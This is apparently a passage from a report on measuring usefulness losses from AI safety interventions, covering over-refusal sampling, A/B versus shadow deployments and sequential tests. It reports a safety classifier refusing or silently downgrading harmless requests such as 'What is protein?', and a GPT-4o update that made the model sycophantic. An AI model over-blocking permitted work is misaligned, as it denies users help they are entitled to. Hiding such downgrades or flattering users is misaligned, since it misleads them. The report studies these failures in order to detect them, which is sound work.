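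To estimate the rate of over-refusal, people need to label a random sample of the flagged queries. Suppose the filter flags 500 of a million queries, and raters label 200 of these and judge 120 to be legitimate. The estimated rate of over-refusal is 60% of 0.05%, or 0.03%, with a 95% interval from about 0.027% to 0.033%. Without labels, the developer knows only that over-refusals are at most 0.05% of queries.

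This takes less work than most human evaluation because an external filter can harm only the conversations it flags. A change to the model's weights can make any answer worse, so raters would have to compare answers across all traffic.

A count of refusals also misses filters that send the user to a weaker model, because the user still gets a reply. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, does this when its classifier blocks a biology request. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, although the same question later got a normal answer.

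At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when another of Fable 5's safeguards, for requests about developing frontier language models, lowered the quality of their answers. After complaints, Anthropic made the downgrades visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In August, Anthropic reported that it had retrained the biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests. A developer measuring how much such a system reduces usefulness should count downgrades as well as refusals and make both visible, since users can't report a downgrade they don't know about.

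### Losses that the tests missed

The following cases involve software bugs, cost savings and style changes. None was a safety intervention, but safety interventions go through similar tests before release.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, but only under particular server conditions.

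Anthropic's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Test size would also have been a problem. Suppose a misrouted request was 10 percentage points more likely to fail. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average loss is 0.08 points, and detecting it with 80% power at 10% discordance takes about 970,000 items. At the peak, when 16% were misrouted, the loss is 1.6 points and about 2,400 items are enough. A test of either size would have missed the loss if it ran on servers that received no misrouted requests.

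The loss was also uneven across users, which the average does not show. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. A small average loss can therefore be a large loss for some users, and a developer can detect this by recording results by user.

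Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline in Claude Code to three changes. One introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for more than an hour. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use because few of these involved resuming an idle session, and a benchmark of 100,000 fresh conversations would have missed it for the same reason.

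The second change is more like safety work. To make the model less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Anthropic then removed the instruction four days after its release.

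The worst result from many evaluations is partly due to chance, so the true loss may have been smaller than 3%. However, two models scored lower on the same evaluation, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation. Safety instructions can work in the same way, because an instruction to add warnings or avoid certain details also changes how the model writes during unrelated tasks.

In the third case, the tests did detect a loss, but Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept it. More test items could not have prevented this mistake about the margin. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning because internal tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change after about a month.

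A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no evaluation before deployment tracked sycophancy. User approval was a poor measure of the problem because people may well enjoy flattery. Live testing can therefore also miss a regression if it measures the wrong thing.

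These accounts show that even a narrow confidence interval applies only to the conditions tested. For a safety intervention, the test should include long and resumed sessions, the default settings and the full system that users will reach. The accounts can't show how often test suites miss a capability loss, because the public hears about a missed loss only after someone notices it, and companies seldom publish the losses that their tests caught.

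### What live traffic can measure

Live traffic contains rare requests and long sessions in their real proportions, and it reveals faults in parts of the system that a benchmark bypasses. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. This combines benchmark testing with observation of live traffic, since the questions have known answers but run on the same servers as users' requests.

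Real requests come without an answer key. A developer can count refusals, complaints and repeated attempts, but these counts can miss confident wrong answers because users may not notice them. Few users send feedback, and those who do may not be typical. In both of Anthropic's accounts, the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Privacy limits what the developer can check. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, and it says this slowed the 2025 investigation. The same restrictions make it harder to label flagged queries. A developer could ask users for permission, but those who agree may send less sensitive requests than the rest, and a safety filter is least likely to block such requests.

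The users also change, so a school holiday or a news story can alter a comparison of refusals in the weeks before and after a release. People adapt to the intervention too. If chemistry students leave after several refusals, the refusal rate falls and the filter appears to have improved.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version, so changes over time don't bias the comparison. Assignment should be by user, and the analysis should treat each user as a cluster. An A/B test can also show whether users leave. A shadow deployment can't show this because nobody experiences the new filter during it.

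A shadow deployment, however, needs far less data to count refusals. Suppose a filter truly raises the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points, and the developer wants to show that the increase is less than 0.2 points. If the model already refuses 1% of conversations, an A/B test needs about 56,000 independent conversations in each group for 80% power. A shadow deployment needs about 3,900 in total, and the filter passes if it adds at most three blocks. This test extends the auditors' zero-error rule to permit a few errors.

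A shadow test of a retrained model is harder. The developer can generate the new model's answer to a real request without showing it to the user, but the user's later messages respond to the old model's answer, so only the first difference between the two models' answers is a fair comparison.

### Checking every day and stopping at a good moment

Live data arrive continuously, so a developer will be tempted to check the result each day and declare success as soon as the interval fits inside the margin. Kotawala warned about this repeated testing, which raises the false positive rate.

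A single non-inferiority test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of passing an intervention whose true loss equals the margin. If the developer tests after each of several equal batches and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to about 8% with two looks, 13% with five and 17% with ten. With 30 daily looks it is roughly a quarter, and if the developer never stopped checking, every such intervention would eventually pass.

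One remedy is the interim testing that Wei and colleagues recommended for human evaluations. Requiring the measured loss to be 2.12 standard errors below the margin, instead of 1.645, keeps the overall error rate at 5% across five equally spaced checks of the data. The maximum sample must be about a quarter larger, but the test can finish early when the intervention does little harm.

A sequential probability ratio test lets the developer look after every conversation. It compares how well two possible rates explain the data. For a filter in shadow deployment, the developer might choose 0.05% as a good rate of additional refusals and 0.2% as the margin. The test starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each conversation:

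- if the filter adds no refusal, multiply the score by 0.9995/0.998, or about 1.0015;
- if it adds a refusal, multiply the score by 0.0005/0.002, or 0.25.

The filter passes when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.2% or higher, the score has at most a 1/20 (5%) chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer looks. With no additional refusals, the filter passes after 1,995 conversations, and each additional refusal raises the requirement by about 924. A fixed test with no refusals would need 1,497, so being able to look at any time requires about 500 more conversations in the best case. If the true rate is 0.05%, the filter passes after about 3,700 conversations on average.

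The developer also withdraws the release if the same score falls to 1/20. Three additional refusals within roughly the first 770 conversations would be enough. A filter whose true rate is 0.05% has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering this alarm. A developer who instead ran a separate 5% test on each day's data would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

The guarantee assumes that conversations are independent and that a bad filter is bad throughout the test. One user who triggers 50 refusals in an afternoon would break the first assumption, so the developer should count each user only once. Weekend traffic may contain less laboratory work than weekday traffic, which would break the second. Running the test for at least a full week helps, even if the score reaches 20 on a Sunday.

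After its 2026 problems, Anthropic said that it would use a more gradual release for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a waiting period and a broader set of evaluations. A gradual release limits how many users a capability loss affects if tests missed it, but a small first group provides little data for detecting that loss. The developer therefore needs to calculate how many conversations the group must produce before the release can expand.
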